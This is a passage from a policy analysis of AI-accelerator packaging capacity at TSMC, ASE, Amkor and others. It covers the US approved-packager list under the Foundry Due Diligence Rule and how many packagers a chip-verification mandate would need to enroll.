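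ASE's executives have confirmed that the full-process business exists and is growing, but have been less specific about how it came about. On the July call, an investment analyst suggested another explanation: TSMC is moving to newer kinds of packaging and leaving some older ones to ASE. Both explanations could be true of different products. The difference matters for a mandate because TSMC decides where the work goes in the analyst's version, while the designers decide in Mirror Daily's.

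A government might want to run a packaging mandate through TSMC alone, given TSMC's share of advanced logic dies. TSMC can install the verification feature if it packages the dies itself, or write the duty into the subcontract if it hires a subcontractor. For on-substrate work, its technology license also gives it leverage.

If the wafers go straight to ASE, TSMC sells only the silicon. It doesn't handle the HBM or see the finished accelerator, and it has no packaging contract that could include a duty. TSMC's license may not help either, because ASE and SPIL have their own processes. The analysts' estimates of LEAP revenue include ASE's FoCoS and SPIL's FoCoS-Bridge, two fan-out processes that can do some of what CoWoS does.

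TSMC could still ship accelerator wafers only to enrolled packagers, but it might no longer know how many good dies it had supplied. ASE already does chip probing, and if it also probed these wafers, it would supply the good-die count meant to check its own output.

Understating the yield slightly could hide many accelerators. If 70 percent of the dies work on 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, the packager has 42,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 65 percent, it declares only 39,000, and the other 3,000 are enough for 1,500 accelerators with two dies each. TSMC knows from its other customers roughly what yield to expect, so it would notice a large lie but might miss a difference of five percentage points. Inspectors would want the raw test records from the probing machines, or a second company to retest a sample.

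The direct route has an advantage for a mandate because a single company does both steps, so there is no dispute about which packager should install the feature and which should check it. That company handles the bare dies, the HBM and the finished package, and inspectors could follow an accelerator through one company's records. But the government would have to enroll ASE and SPIL separately rather than treat them as extensions of TSMC.

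For now, a Taiwanese law could cover both TSMC and ASE's new automated lines, although a duty on TSMC alone would not cover ASE's. Wu told investors that ASE would develop these lines in Taiwan and move them abroad only once they were efficient.

### Capacity in wafers

CoWoS capacity is normally given in interposer wafers per month. The available figures for TSMC come from outside the company, and nearly every new estimate has been higher than the last. In December 2025 the research firm Counterpoint expected TSMC to reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *CoWoS Packaging Demand Surges*. By March 2026, according to Zeng, TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. In August, TrendForce relayed a press projection that capacity would grow from about 70,000 in 2025 to between 130,000 and 140,000 by the end of 2026. These sources may define capacity differently,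 which could explain part of the rise.

Even at the highest figure, TrendForce's press source expected supply to fall about 20 percent short of demand in 2026. The source also reported that Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for the year, more than half of TSMC's capacity. If capacity grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 135,000, TSMC can process about 1.2 million that year, and Nvidia's share is closer to two-thirds. Nvidia's choice of packager would then affect coverage more than the choices of all TSMC's other CoWoS customers combined.

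TSMC's own expansion would add capacity for 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month in about a year, at least fourteen times SPIL's total capacity when it received its first chip-on-wafer orders. Other packagers can therefore grow very quickly from a low base while TSMC's share of accelerators declines only slowly.

Investment analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 project that ASE's on-substrate output for TSMC will rise from 750,000 units in 2026 to 1.47 million in 2027. The units are presumably wafers, in which case ASE would finish well over half of what TSMC starts in 2026. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that many accelerators already pass through a second company before they reach a server. A mandate could have that company check what TSMC installed, which would give inspectors two sets of records for the same accelerator.

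Comparable projections for full process are harder to find because ASE reports this business in dollars. Converting revenue into a number of accelerators requires the price per package, which may differ a good deal between server processors and GPUs. The $300 million therefore shows little more than that ASE's lines are working at some scale.

A packaging line can also be too small to interest Nvidia or AMD but large enough to matter to inspectors of a treaty on large training runs. Suppose one interposer wafer yields 15 accelerators, each as powerful as an H100. A line of 500 wafers a month, less than half a percent of TSMC's projected capacity, would then produce 90,000 H100-equivalents a year. SPIL's early line had somewhere near this capacity. The largest data centers of 2026 hold several times as many accelerators, but a cluster of 90,000 can still train a large model.

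### ASE's targets

ASE has raised its forecast for LEAP three times in 2026. CNA reported the February and April figures. Chief financial officer Joseph Tung gave the July increase on the call, and 聯合新聞網's *日月光上調資本支出 全力搶食測試、CPO大餅* reported his October figures. ASE raised its investment plan, which covers buildings and equipment for the whole group, at the same time. Subtracting the later increases gives the plan's totals for February and April.

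| 2026 | LEAP revenue expected for the year | Planned investment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| February | $3.2 billion | about $7 billion |
| April | over $3.5 billion | about $8.5 billion |
| July | about $3.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October | $4 billion | $11.5 billion |

All of these are company statements. ASE also aims to double LEAP revenue in 2027, to about $8 billion. Analysts cited by 聯合新聞網 forecast $4.14 billion for 2026 and $8.41 billion for 2027, and put the market's general expectation for 2027 at $7.5 billion.

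The forecast for full process has barely changed. Early in the year ASE expected it to make up about 10 percent of LEAP, according to the summary in StatementDog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That was about $320 million at the time. In July Tung said that full process was on track for about $300 million, and a later press report repeated the figure. So the $800 million that ASE added to its LEAP forecast during 2026 came from other work, probably mostly on-substrate packaging and testing.

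One reason may be that the new lines take time to start. According to MarketBeat's (2026) automatically generated summary of ASE's April call, the lines need large sets of matched machines, which ASE was still tuning and qualifying, and it expected most of the growth in the fourth quarter. According to 魏's *〈日月光法說〉今年LEAP營收估逾35億美元 明年再翻倍*, ASE's view in July was that the main risk to its 2027 target was whether plants, equipment, yields and production would be ready on time, more than demand.

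ASE expects more than $1 billion from full process in 2027, and yields are already good enough for volume shipments, according to 聯合新聞網's *日月光10月營收威風！業績連四月攻頂 先進封測躍集團投資重心*. *ASX's LEAP Demand Accelerates*, an article for investors by Mukherjee, gives the same figure. The $1 billion is less well supported than the $300 million, which Tung stated himself on the July call, when he promised only substantial growth for the next year. If the $1 billion figure is right, full process will more than triple but still be only about an eighth of LEAP.

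ASE spent slightly more on testing equipment than on packaging equipment in the third quarter of 2026: $1,067 million and $991 million, out of a total of $2.1 billion. In April it broke ground on a $3.4 billion testing campus in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, whose two phases should open in April and October 2027. The campus will add places where an inspector could read a chip's identity at final test, but no capacity to join dies to HBM.

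### Plans at Amkor, Intel and Powertech

Amkor's largest project is in Arizona. In late 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $7 billion, according to the summary in StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said in July 2026 that the company's projections showed the first phase as fully committed, although construction was still under way. Amkor has a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging and test capacity in Arizona.

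Amkor also has a multi-year agreement with Nvidia. CMC Markets' *AMKR Stock* values it at up to $1.5 billion, with much of the investment going to Arizona. The summary of the July call describes the $1.5 billion as an advance payment that Amkor expects in 2027 and will count as revenue as it provides the services. Under the agreement, Nvidia helps pay for packaging capacity outside TSMC, as AMD reportedly does by backing ASE. A designer that can do this for commercial reasons could also do it to avoid a mandate it disliked, though it would have to start years ahead.

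The rest of Amkor's expansion is mostly in Asia. It expects to finish a new assembly and test building at Songdo in South Korea by the end of 2026. It is also moving phone module production from Korea to Vietnam to make room for data-center chips. More cleanroom space at Gwangju should support growth from 2028. Amkor plans to spend $2.5 billion to $3 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of it on buildings. Packages with embedded bridges, Amkor's nearest equivalent to EMIB, should reach volume production only after 2028.

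Mukherjee writes that Intel reported significant interest from outside customers in its packaging in the third quarter of 2026 and is expanding in New Mexico and Malaysia to meet demand in 2027, but the article gives no volumes. Intel may still matter more than its current output suggests, because it can offer accelerator designers a process that doesn't depend on TSMC's interposers or license. On the July call, Wu declined to say whether EMIB or CoWoS was better. He said he had seen about a thousand designs in his forty years in packaging, and that perhaps twenty would last.

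Powertech's spending is harder to separate out. *矽格、台星科、南茂...台廠封測小巨人出列！台積電、日月光砸近兆元衝刺最先進封裝製程* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese business magazine 今周刊, estimates that six OSATs (ASE, Amkor, Powertech, JCET, Tongfu and King Yuan) will invest a combined $19 billion or so in 2026. That total includes $10.5 billion for ASE, which was its plan before the October increase, and $1.57 billion for King Yuan. Subtracting those amounts and Amkor's own figure leaves about $4 billion for Powertech and the two Chinese companies, JCET and Tongfu, together.

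TSMC, by comparison, will spend $6 billion to $12.8 billion on packaging, testing, the masks used in chipmaking and similar items, according to Toyo Keizai's *〈総額5兆円規模〉台湾の半導体後工程に巨額設備投資額* (2026). The six OSATs may be investing more than TSMC in packaging and testing. But much of their money goes to testing and ordinary packaging, so these totals are a poor guide to who will package accelerators.

Packaging AI accelerators does seem to require a large budget. An official at Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute told 今周刊 that smaller packagers can hardly compete with TSMC and ASE on GPUs and other large multi-die packages, because the equipment is too expensive and the technology too difficult. He expects them to rely on low-volume custom chips for products such as cars, robots and drones. Wu also said that "very few manufacturers" can make the hardware AI needs, though he has more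 of a commercial interest in saying so than the official does.

### When spare capacity might appear

A designer can avoid an enrolled packager only if another packager has spare capacity, and in 2026 there is little anywhere. ASE reported average utilization of 80 to 85 percent in the second quarter, but said that nearly everything was full apart from lines it was still bringing into service. Amkor's average was in the 70s, with several of its technologies at full capacity. With TSMC also short of capacity, a designer who disliked a verification feature would have trouble placing a large order elsewhere, whatever the law said.

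This protection comes from the shortage and would weaken as the shortage eases. ASE has 22 building projects under way in Taiwan and expects more than half of them to start supporting revenue through 2027. Intel also plans to add capacity in 2027. Amkor expects its Arizona plant to run well below capacity at first and to reduce profits in 2027 and 2028. Demand has repeatedly exceeded forecasts, so new lines may fill as fast as they open. If they don't, some packagers will be looking for customers around 2027 and 2028.

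Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding secure hardware to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between late 2027 and late 2029, so the first verification features might be ready just as designers regained a choice of packagers. If a government waited for the hardware before enrolling anyone, the new plants could already have signed their customers by then.

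## The United States list of approved packagers

The United States already keeps a list of approved packagers, which it created for export control without requiring new hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the list on January 16, 2025, as part of what is usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The list named 24 companies whose statements about a finished chip the bureau would accept. Companies had about two weeks to comply with the rule.

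The rule responded to news, reported by Alper for Reuters, that dies TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had been found in Huawei's accelerators. Until then, foundries had relied largely on their customers' statements about a chip's performance. Guidance from October 2023 called for foundries to examine more closely any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits, and a foundry asked to make a chip with 45 billion transistors had no guidance on how to check the customer's statements.

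### Which dies the Bureau presumes to be accelerators

The limit belongs to a category of controlled goods numbered 3A090.a and is based on a chip's "total processing performance". This score is the trillions of operations per second on the chip's datasheet multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip is in the category if it scores at least 4,800, which is the score of a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with a lower score is also in the category if it scores at least 1,600 and has a score of 5.92 or more per square millimeter of die. For example, a chip that scores 2,400 with a die area of 400 square millimeters is in the category because it scores 6 per square millimeter.

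A foundry can't determine either figure from a wafer, but it knows which manufacturing process it used and can learn the finished chip's transistor count from the packager. The Bureau therefore based the rule on those two facts. The Bureau presumes that any logic die made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process, or with the non-planar transistors typical of such processes, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, when they export a chip or transfer it within a country. Unless they can rebut it, they have to treat the chip as an accelerator, which under the January 2025 rules required a license for every destination.

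A phone processor therefore counts as an accelerator until somebody the Bureau trusts says otherwise.

### Who can vouch for a chip

*BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes three ways to rebut the presumption, each of which relies on a different company to vouch for the chip.

1. *The designer.* An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet showing that the chip is below the performance limits. The Bureau approved 33 designers at the start, from Nvidia and Apple to Boeing and the payments company Block. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent company in China or Macau, and gives the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau.
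2. *The foundry.* If the foundry packages the die itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, it can state that the finished chip is below a transistor threshold.
3. *An approved packager.* If a company on the approved OSAT list packages the die, that company can make the same statement.

The threshold is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for transactions completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

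An approved packager attests to the total number of transistors on the advanced logic dies in a package. It normally estimates each die's count from the die's area. This method tends to overstate the count, so an estimated total below 30 billion is safe. In close cases, the packager can run design software on the chip's layout file instead. Memory dies and logic dies made on older processes don't count, so a security chiplet made on an old process would add nothing to the total. To use the higher thresholds from 2027, the packager also has to state that the package contains no HBM.

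The packager doesn't have to say how fast the chip is, who will own it or where it will go. The Bureau reasons that a chip below the threshold is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, whatever its designer says.

### A die just under the threshold

The Bureau's example of hiding a large chip in smaller dies uses a die just below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors. The Bureau gives no other figures for this example.

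Suppose the die measures 600 square millimeters and the process fits 80 million transistors per square millimeter, for a total of 48 billion. Suppose also that the die does 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 3,200 and a density of about 5.3. The die alone is below both limits in 3A090.a, although a lower category with fewer restricted destinations would still cover it if it were meant for data centers. The customer then has a packager join two of these dies to HBM. The product now has 96 billion transistors and a score of 6,400, a third above the limit of 4,800, but the foundry has seen only a die with 48 billion transistors and no memory.

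Under the 2025 rule, the presumption applies to this die from the start because of the process used to make it. If the customer is neither an approved nor an authorized designer, the foundry needs an approved packager to state that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An honest packager couldn't say that about a package containing even one of these dies. If the customer switched to a die with 20 billion transistors, a package with one die would meet the limit, but a package with two would exceed it at 40 billion.

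The arrangement's main weakness is that a packager can make its statement before the wafers ship, so it could promise one die per package and later put in two. Comparing the number of dies received with the number of packages shipped would expose this, but the rule doesn't require approved packagers to report how many packages they make. Foundries report quantities every quarter, but only for chips they make for authorized designers. The Bureau says it may impose reporting requirements on approved packagers if it has national security or foreign policy concerns about them.

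### The 24 companies

The list includes six companies better known for making dies or whole chips: TSMC, Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, United Microelectronics Corporation and IBM. They need to be on it because a company acting as a foundry can vouch only for dies it made itself. When Intel packages a die from TSMC, for example, it acts as an outside packager.

ASE, Amkor and Powertech are the large OSATs on the list. The other 15 companies are Ardentec, Doosan Tesna, Fabrinet, Giga Solution, HT Micron, KESM, LB Semicon, Micro Silicon Electronics, Nepes, QP Technologies, Raytek, SFA Semicon, Shinko, Sigurd and Steco. Several of these are small, and some, such as Ardentec in Taiwan and Doosan Tesna in South Korea, mainly sell testing.

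Of TrendForce's ten largest OSATs by 2024 revenue, only ASE, Amkor and Powertech are on the list. JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and WiseRoad are ineligible because they are Chinese. Hana Micron, King Yuan and ChipMOS are based in South Korea and Taiwan, so the location of their headquarters wouldn't stop them from applying. Being on the list also doesn't show that a company can do 2.5D packaging, which is one reason that the number of companies on it, 24, is a poor guide to how many packagers a mandate would need to cover.

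The Bureau says it chose these companies by looking for OSATs that were already working on advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside China, Macau and other embargoed countries. It and other export-control agencies then vetted them case by case, using public information and other information available to the government. They considered each company's compliance with export controls, its ownership, its trade in chips and its ability to guard against diversion. In its explanation, the Bureau does not mention plant visits or any technical test of whether a company could count transistors.

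### Applying for a place

A company that wants to join the list must send the Bureau a request for an advisory opinion. In the request, the company gives its ownership, its subsidiaries, the address of every site, and any relationship with a government or military organization. It also lists the advanced chips it expects to handle, with their technical specifications and known uses, and describes how it will keep records. An executive with authority to bind the company signs a certificate of compliance.

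The End-User Review Committee, which includes several agencies, decides whether to approve each applicant. It can consider whether to visit the applicant before approval and how good export controls are in the applicant's home country. A refusal creates no new license requirement, and the company may apply again. Approval depends on the facts staying the same, so an approved company must promptly report material changes, and the committee can suspend or revoke its status.

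Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. These reviews are the closest part of the process to inspection under a packaging mandate, but the rule doesn't set a schedule of visits or specify what officials would examine. It is also unclear how far this requirement applies to the original 24. The rule describes how the Bureau vetted them but doesn't describe how they applied, and it provides only for "supplemental outreach" to ensure that they continue to comply. A government that copied this approach would need its first packagers to consent to inspections too, since they would probably include the largest.

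A company is ineligible if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau excludes these companies because they might come under pressure to mislead foundries. It does not claim that Chinese packagers are less competent.

Eligibility depends more on ownership than on location. Tongfu's plant in Penang, Malaysia, is ineligible because its parent company is Chinese. A plant in China that belongs to an approved company is harder to classify. A foundry that does its own packaging must do it outside China and Macau, but the January text sets no such condition for an approved packager. TSMC's reported refusal to ship to approved companies' plants in China therefore goes further than the text requires.

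### What the list leaves out

The rule doesn't require any feature to be built into the chip, and the packager's statement is most useful for chips that a packaging mandate would ignore. Current accelerators have far more than 30 billion transistors, so no packager can truthfully state that one has fewer. A company that wants to ship an accelerator needs a license or an exception from licensing, and the approved OSAT list matters little for either. One exception in the January 2025 rule let a foundry send controlled dies from approved or authorized designers to a private company for production, as long as neither the company nor its parent was in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The exception didn't require the company to be on the list. Under the text as written, TSMC could have sent Nvidia's dies to a packager that the Bureau had never vetted.

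A place on the list is therefore closer to permission to certify that a chip is *not* an accelerator. For a packaging mandate, a government would need a different list, of the companies that package accelerators, and a ban on anyone else packaging them. The Bureau's rule contains no such ban. An unlisted packager can still package advanced phone chips if an approved designer supplies the datasheet.

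The rule covers only goods under US jurisdiction. That jurisdiction is broad, because the Bureau claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools, and TSMC's advanced dies depend on all three. But the system works because foundries outside China want to stay on good terms with the United States, and SMIC lacks that incentive to comply.

### What the industry asked for

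Besides complaining about timing, testing companies and subsidiaries, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the Bureau for clarifications and exemptions, including one for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. It was willing to limit this exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection. Without that limit, a customer could use the exemption for small dies and have a packager join several of them.

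The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which a foundry puts several customers' designs side by side so that they can share the cost of prototypes. Each design normally yields a few hundred dies. The association argued that the risk of a more powerful package is low because each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer. This doesn't address the Bureau's example, where each die's count is also fixed and the extra performance comes from joining two dies. The argument from small volumes is better. The association suggested a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. With two dies per package, 600 dies would make only 300 accelerators, though a customer could accumulate more over time through repeated orders.

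Another request concerned test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes and sends out for packaging. Since the chips go back to the foundry, an exemption would carry little risk as long as somebody confirmed their return.

The association wanted the Bureau to exclude dummy transistors from the count. These transistors do no work, but chip designers add them to keep etching and polishing even across the die. Excluding them makes no difference if the packager multiplies area by density, because that method counts how many transistors could fit on the die, not how many are there. It matters if the packager uses the layout file. Under the rule, that method counts both "active and passive" transistors, which may or may not settle whether dummy transistors are included.

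The association proposed that the approved parent should be able to make the statement on behalf of a company with a location in an embargoed country. This would be convenient for packagers with plants in China, but the Bureau would then rely on a head office abroad for facts about a plant that US officials might find hard to visit. A packaging mandate that approved companies instead of plants would have the same problem.

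The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the rule since then, but not in the ways the association wanted. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only dates for designers. A later rule, from November 2026, made the presumption harder to rebut for some chips.

### Chinese designers and Taiwanese packagers

The list seems to have affected the packaging market almost immediately. In February 2025, TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China's Order Shift* (2025) relayed a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that Chinese designers were moving orders to ASE and Powertech, two packagers in Taiwan. No Chinese designer had approved status, so the obvious alternative for a die from TSMC or another foreign foundry was an approved packager, and no Chinese packager was on the list.

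This account comes from one newspaper, two weeks after the compliance date, and gives no volumes. It also slightly overstates how strict the rule was by suggesting that these chips could have no HBM, whereas the January text allowed HBM in any chip below 30 billion transistors. Still, one would expect the rule to cause the reported shift, because the foundries that made the dies wanted to comply and needed a statement that a packager such as JCET could not supply.

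The episode suggests that a list of approved packagers can shift work to them when foundries have a reason to insist on it. Some Chinese designers apparently accepted a foreign packager to keep a foreign foundry. But their chips were below the threshold, and the rule required no new hardware in them. Under a packaging mandate, a designer might resist more if moving to an enrolled packager also meant accepting a verification feature in the product.

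### Changes since January 2025

Commercial Times described an updated list in February 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025), current to June 14 of that year, has the same 24 companies as the original list and cites no later amendment.

The rule's best-known deadline applied to designers. The rule originally allowed a designer in Taiwan or an eligible allied country to count as authorized until April 13, 2026, if it gave the foundry the information for the foundry's reports. After that date, the designer would also have to apply for approved status, and its authorization would end 180 days after it applied. On April 7, the Bureau moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, saying this would give companies more time to apply and its staff more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions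 and 20 more approved designers. Under these terms, a designer that applies on the last day would keep its authorization until late June 2027.

Packagers never had an equivalent of authorized status. A packager is on the list or it is not.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, also from January 2025, and would replace it. This caused more trouble because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule depended on the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement. If nobody needs a license to send accelerators to Singapore, for example, presuming that a chip is an accelerator has no effect on its sale there.

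This was not a formal repeal. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it left older license requirements in place, and the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that exports to companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, still needed a license. But the guidance didn't settle what a foundry should do about an unvetted design company in a third country that was secretly buying for a Chinese firm.

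Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the administration had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the rule effective. In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), called the rule's status ambiguous, asked the Bureau to confirm that it still applied, and wrote that to his committee's knowledge TSMC and other foundries had followed it throughout.

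If Moolenaar is right, the foundries' caution kept the system going for more than a year while its legal basis was in doubt. They had good reason to be careful, since TSMC, as he notes in his letter, faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo dies. A packaging mandate could run into the same difficulty if its penalties were in a separate law that a later government stopped enforcing. Packagers with less at stake than TSMC might not wait for clarification.

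The Bureau acted in November 2026 with a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule and requires a license worldwide when foundries and packagers transfer certain chips for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The license requirement closes the gap Warren and Moolenaar described. It also affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel, who cannot qualify as authorized and so need full approval.

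The same rule gives less weight to an approved packager's statements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the rule narrows the options for rebutting the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), an article by a small news outlet, reports, citing the preamble, that designers located in, or ultimately owned from, three groups of countries that include China can no longer rebut the presumption unless they are approved or authorized. If that is correct, an approved packager can still count the transistors in a chip from a Chinese designer with neither status, but the foundry can't release the dies on the basis of that count.

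The orders that reportedly went to ASE and Powertech in 2025 may therefore be at risk. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments for Chinese and other designers after the rule took effect on November 19, while it reviewed them for compliance. According to The Vanguard USA, TSMC had not confirmed this. The rule's terms could still change, because the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

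## How many packagers a mandate would have to enroll

The US list names 24 companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security trusts to count transistors, but a packaging mandate would have to enroll the companies that package accelerators. The number depends on which step the mandate regulates, whether the government counts companies or plants, and how much coverage it wants. With the easiest choices, one company would have been enough in 2025. With the hardest, the government would have to enroll about a dozen, some of them Chinese, and would have trouble knowing whether it had found them all.

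### How the count works

The enrollment count is the smallest number of packagers whose combined share of a year's accelerators reaches the target. If the packagers' shares, ranked from largest to smallest, are s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on, the count for a target t is the smallest n for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ t.

Suppose five packagers have 80, 12, 5, 2.5 and 0.5 percent of output. The two largest together have 92 percent, so enrolling them is enough to cover 90 percent. Covering 99 percent takes four packagers, and covering 99.9 percent takes all five, even though the fifth has only 0.5 percent of output.

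A government therefore can't leave out any packager whose share is larger than the gap between the target and 100 percent. To cover 99.9 percent of accelerators, it has to enroll every packager that handles more than one in a thousand. The count is a minimum because it is only enough if the enrolled packagers comply and designers don't move their orders.

### Shares of accelerators and shares of capacity

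The trade newspaper and research firm DIGITIMES estimated that around 8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators would use "CoWoS-like" packaging in 2025, meaning a process similar to TSMC's CoWoS at another company. TSMC would package the other 92 percent or so. For 2027, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million accelerators, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent and other companies packaging the remaining 3.7 million or so.

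TSMC's share looks much smaller when measured by capacity. DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-like lines to make up 28 percent of the world's 1.313 million wafers of capacity in 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC will have capacity for 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and OSATs another 50,000 to 60,000, which would give TSMC between 67 and 74 percent of their combined capacity.

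The two measures differ mainly because OSATs use much of their capacity for other products. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC's lines are full and that it gives accelerators priority, so orders for server processors go to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, which summarizes the DIGITIMES research, forecasts that demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor will reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure. Two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, account for most of the growth.

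Shares of accelerators are the right basis for the count, because a mandate wouldn't apply to server processors. But capacity shows how much work designers could move away from an enrolled packager. DIGITIMES expects ASE to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. If they used a tenth of that capacity for accelerators, at 14 packages per wafer, they would produce about 1.1 million a year, or 4 percent of the world total. Both would first have to qualify those lines for HBM. A government would still be wise to enroll ASE and Amkor early, even if their current output were too small for the target to require it.

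### Four buyers are not four packagers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The estimate covers the buyers of that capacity, so it doesn't show how many packagers supplied it.

Epoch AI also takes its supply figure from estimates of TSMC's capacity alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the four designers' share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 87 percent, and the total capacity works out to roughly 640,000 wafers. If other packagers had supplied another 100,000 wafers, all to the same four designers, the designers would have received 89 percent of the larger total, and TSMC would have supplied 86 percent of it instead of 100 percent.

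The quarterly estimates show the same problem. The four designers' share of TSMC's capacity fell from 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 83 percent in the second because TSMC was adding lines quickly, so the drop doesn't imply that a new packager had appeared. Epoch AI describes the remainder as a mixture of designers it doesn't track, unused capacity, stock held by partners, and error, so it isn't an estimate of missing packagers either.

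Large buyers also use several packagers. In July 2025, SemiMedia (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need about 595,000 wafers in 2026, with 510,000 from TSMC and about 80,000 from Amkor and ASE. The Amkor and ASE wafers were for products that included the Vera processor and car chips, so they are weak evidence about accelerators, but they show that Nvidia works with three packagers.

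Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says that TSMC "essentially" controls CoWoS capacity. The DIGITIMES shares broadly support this for accelerators, but it is an assumption of Epoch AI's calculation, not a result.

The small number of buyers could also help a mandate. All four designers are American, so the United States could order them to use only enrolled packagers, wherever those packagers are. Such an order would not affect Huawei or Cambricon, two Chinese designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

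### The count for each target

The table gives the number of packagers for the step that joins logic dies to HBM (chip-on-wafer in CoWoS) and for the on-substrate step. A company and its subsidiaries count as one packager, so ASE includes SPIL.

| Coverage target | Accelerators a year outside the mandate, at 2027 output | Joining step, 2025 | Joining step, 2027 | On-substrate step, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
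| 90% | 2.6 million | 1 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| 99% | 260,000 | 2–5 | 3–7 | 3–7 |
| 99.9% | 26,000 | 3–8 | 5–12 | 5–12 |

The 1 in the 2025 column is the only entry close to a measurement, and its margin is only two percentage points. The other entries are estimates, because public figures give TSMC's share but do not break down the rest by company. For 2025, DIGITIMES names Amkor, with orders from Nvidia, and SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packager with orders from Huawei.

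For 2027, TSMC alone falls 4.2 percentage points short of 90 percent coverage. Adding one more packager would be enough if it has at least 4.2 of the remaining 14.2 points. If six packagers split those points equally, each has about 2.4, so the government would have to enroll two of them along with TSMC to reach 90 percent, and all six to reach 99 percent. The upper figure for 99.9 percent also includes five small packagers that each handle slightly more than a thousandth of the world's output.

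Chinese packagers could make the true count even higher. If the DIGITIMES total omits some accelerators made in China, every share calculated from it is too high.

To reach a modest coverage target, a mandate would have to enroll slightly more packagers at the on-substrate step because TSMC outsources so much of this work. If the analysts' projection of 1.47 million units for ASE in 2027 refers to wafers, ASE would finish about two-thirds of the 2.165 million wafers that DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need. ASE would then be the largest packager at this step, and a government that enrolled only TSMC would miss most of the output.

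No comparable shares are available for final test. The list of companies to enroll would probably be longer for that step, because it has to include those that test accelerators without packaging them. Nvidia's expansion plan includes King Yuan, the ninth-largest OSAT in 2024, as a testing partner, and People News's *台積電、鴻海入列！輝達擴大合作 矽品、景碩大擴產* reports that King Yuan is extending its testing business to the United States. King Yuan isn't on the Bureau's list of 24, so a government that copied that list would leave out one of Nvidia's testing partners.

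Testing is also growing faster than the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators take three to four times as long to test as the previous Hopper generation, and that the newer Rubin could take seven times as long as Hopper. Designers will need more testers or larger ones, and either would give inspectors more to watch.

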